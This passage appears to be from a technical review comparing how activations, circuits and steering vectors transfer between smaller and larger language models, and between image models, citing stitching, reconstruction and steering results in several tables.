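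An asymmetry does appear in the reconstruction errors, if one keeps the target fixed and changes only the source. The table gives the lowest validation error for three Qwen sources of increasing size and two Llama targets. (The error is a mean squared error after rescaling each layer, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.)

| Source | Into Llama 3.2 1B | Into Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
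| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.1274 | 0.1582 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.1265 | 0.1528 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.1260 | 0.1433 |

A larger source cuts the error by only 1% when the target is the small Llama model, but by 9% when it is the large one. The pattern is similar but weaker with Llama sources, where going from the 1B to the 8B model cuts the error by 2% when the target is Qwen2.5 1.5B and by 5% when it is Qwen2.5 7B. One would expect this if small models contain nearly everything that is linearly predictable in other small models, while large models' activations include something that is easy to read only from other large models. The differences are small, and they come from the settings that did best on the validation prompts, but they agree with the stitching results in a way that the retrieval scores could not.

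The study also trained a simple yes-or-no classifier on the target model's activations to detect wrong answers to trivia questions, then ran it on activations converted from the source model. The classifier's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) was 0.658 for "bigger" into "smaller" and 0.693 for "smaller" into "bigger". Transfer into the "bigger" model also did slightly better on two of the retrieval measures. The classifier uses only one direction in activation space, and a map can convert that direction accurately while converting many others badly.

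### Circuits and image models

In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) transferred information about circuits between models, rather than activations. A circuit is the set of attention heads and feed-forward modules that a model relies on for a particular task. They used a learned matrix to convert importance scores for the source's components into scores for the target's components. They then ran the entire target model, keeping the normal activations of only the top-scoring components and replacing the rest with activations from a corrupted prompt. If the target still behaved as usual, the converted scores had picked out the right components. "Bigger" here means more parameters within one family, and the target does all of the computation.

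They report that going from a larger model to a smaller one is often easier, and compare this to compression being easier than extrapolation. The evidence is thin, since they tabulate the reverse direction for only one pair, the Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Each figure below averages over tasks such as arithmetic and science questions, and an untrained matrix scores 0.25.

| | 1B into 3B | 3B into 1B |
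|---|---|---|
| Matrix trained on the same task | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Matrix trained on a closely related task | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Matrix trained only on the other tasks | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Scores computed directly on the target model | 0.38 | 0.31 |

The downward direction does better when the matrix was fitted on the task or a closely related one, and the two directions do equally well otherwise. The last row shows that some targets are easier to analyse than others even without transfer. The paper's two tables also use different names for the method that produced the importance scores, so it is unclear how closely the two experiments match. These results are at best mild support for an asymmetry, and they concern which components matter to a model rather than what its activations contain.

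Image models allow a comparison without a difference in size. In *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stitched DINOv2, which was trained only on images, to SigLIP2, which was trained on images and text. Both have 24 layers. They froze both models and trained only the stitch, a small two-layer network, to classify satellite photographs. They trained one version of the stitch on this task from the start, and trained the other to make the hybrid reproduce the host's final output before switching to the task. The table gives accuracy in per cent for joins at six depths.

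| Layer of the join | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 into SigLIP2, task only | 25.1 | 39.4 | 52.6 | 62.3 | 68.6 | 68.6 |
| SigLIP2 into DINOv2, task only | 38.7 | 50.7 | 58.3 | 64.4 | 70.4 | 70.1 |
| DINOv2 into SigLIP2, output matching first | 51.7 | 59.8 | 61.1 | 68.0 | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| SigLIP2 into DINOv2, output matching first | 53.8 | 53.8 | 61.9 | 69.6 | 70.4 | 72.2 |

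With task training alone, stitching from SigLIP2 into DINOv2 works better than the reverse at every depth, by almost 14 points at layer 2. With output matching first, most of that difference disappears, and which model is the better source varies with depth. So most of the asymmetry came from training the stitch badly. Mai and colleagues suggest that when the stitch is early, the training signal has to travel back through many frozen layers to reach it, and that starting the stitch from random values makes this worse.

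Loss-trained stitches between language models would face the same difficulty. In the GPT-2 pair, the difficulty would be greater when stitching from the small model into the large one, because more frozen layers follow the cut.

Mai and colleagues also found that hybrids with the better training beat both parent models and self-stitches of either parent with the same small network. So a source can add something its host lacks even when neither model is larger, at least in image classification.

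### Reading a large model's activations with a small model's tools

The down direction has practical uses, such as applying a small model's tools to a large model's activations. *VERS* tests its network for explaining Qwen3 1.7B's activations on activations converted from larger Qwen3 models. The network still worked, but its explanations kept only 0.334 to 0.386 of the variance, a little over half of the 0.632 they kept for the 1.7B model's own activations.

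*BridgeKV* describes another use, in which a large model reads a long prompt once and a small model writes the answer. This saves computation when the answer is long, because the small model runs for each new token instead of the large one. Gorbett and Jana's hybrids can't save computation this way, however well they score, because the whole large model has to run for each token before the small model's output table is applied. Using the large model to read the prompt makes sense only if the benefit of its better reading outweighs what is lost in conversion. The mid-layer down-stitches give reason for caution, since they all did worse than the small model alone, although Chen and colleagues converted activations instead of stored keys and values, and trained their maps on reconstruction.

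### Steering directions that travel upwards

Three papers report that directions taken from small models work in larger ones, which seems to conflict with the evidence above that small models' activations lack what large models need. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, fitted affine maps between the activations of models of different sizes and found that steering vectors from a small model kept their effect in a larger one. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, used linear maps and also report that small models' steering vectors can control larger models. *VERS* moved a direction from a 1.7B model to an 8B model with similar success.

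The short answer is that the large model still does all of its own work. In an up-stitch, the host receives T↑(h_A), and everything it will ever learn about the text has to come through the map. In steering, it receives

h_B + c v P↑,

where h_B is its own activation, v is the small model's steering vector and c is a strength that the researcher chooses. The host's own early layers have run and their result is intact. The only thing that has crossed between the models is one fixed vector, the same for every token and every text. The offset b↑ drops out, because v is a difference between activations, and so does the width limit, because a single direction fits into any number of dimensions.

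Moving one direction can also work despite errors that would make a stitch fail. Suppose the converted vector has a cosine of only 0.5 with the large model's own direction for the behaviour. At twice the strength, it pushes the model as far along the right direction as a perfect vector would at normal strength. It also pushes about 1.7 times that far in unrelated directions, which may do some harm. But if the model still works well enough, the steering counts as a success, and researchers usually try several strengths and keep the best one. A stitch has no strength to tune in this way. Each activation it supplies has to be right in many directions at once, and at the right size, for each token separately, and every error counts towards the loss.

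Steering tests are also coarser than a next-token loss. They usually measure whether the model's answers show a behaviour, such as writing in a given language, and a model can do that while its predictions get somewhat worse overall. So a vector that works in the larger model shows that both models represent the behaviour and that the map gets that one direction roughly right, but not that an affine map could supply the rest of the activation.

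Even single directions don't always transfer equally well both ways. In the Gemma 2 language-steering experiment, the vectors lost more of their effect when moved from the small model to the large one than when moved from large to small, although there too the large model was running on its own activations.
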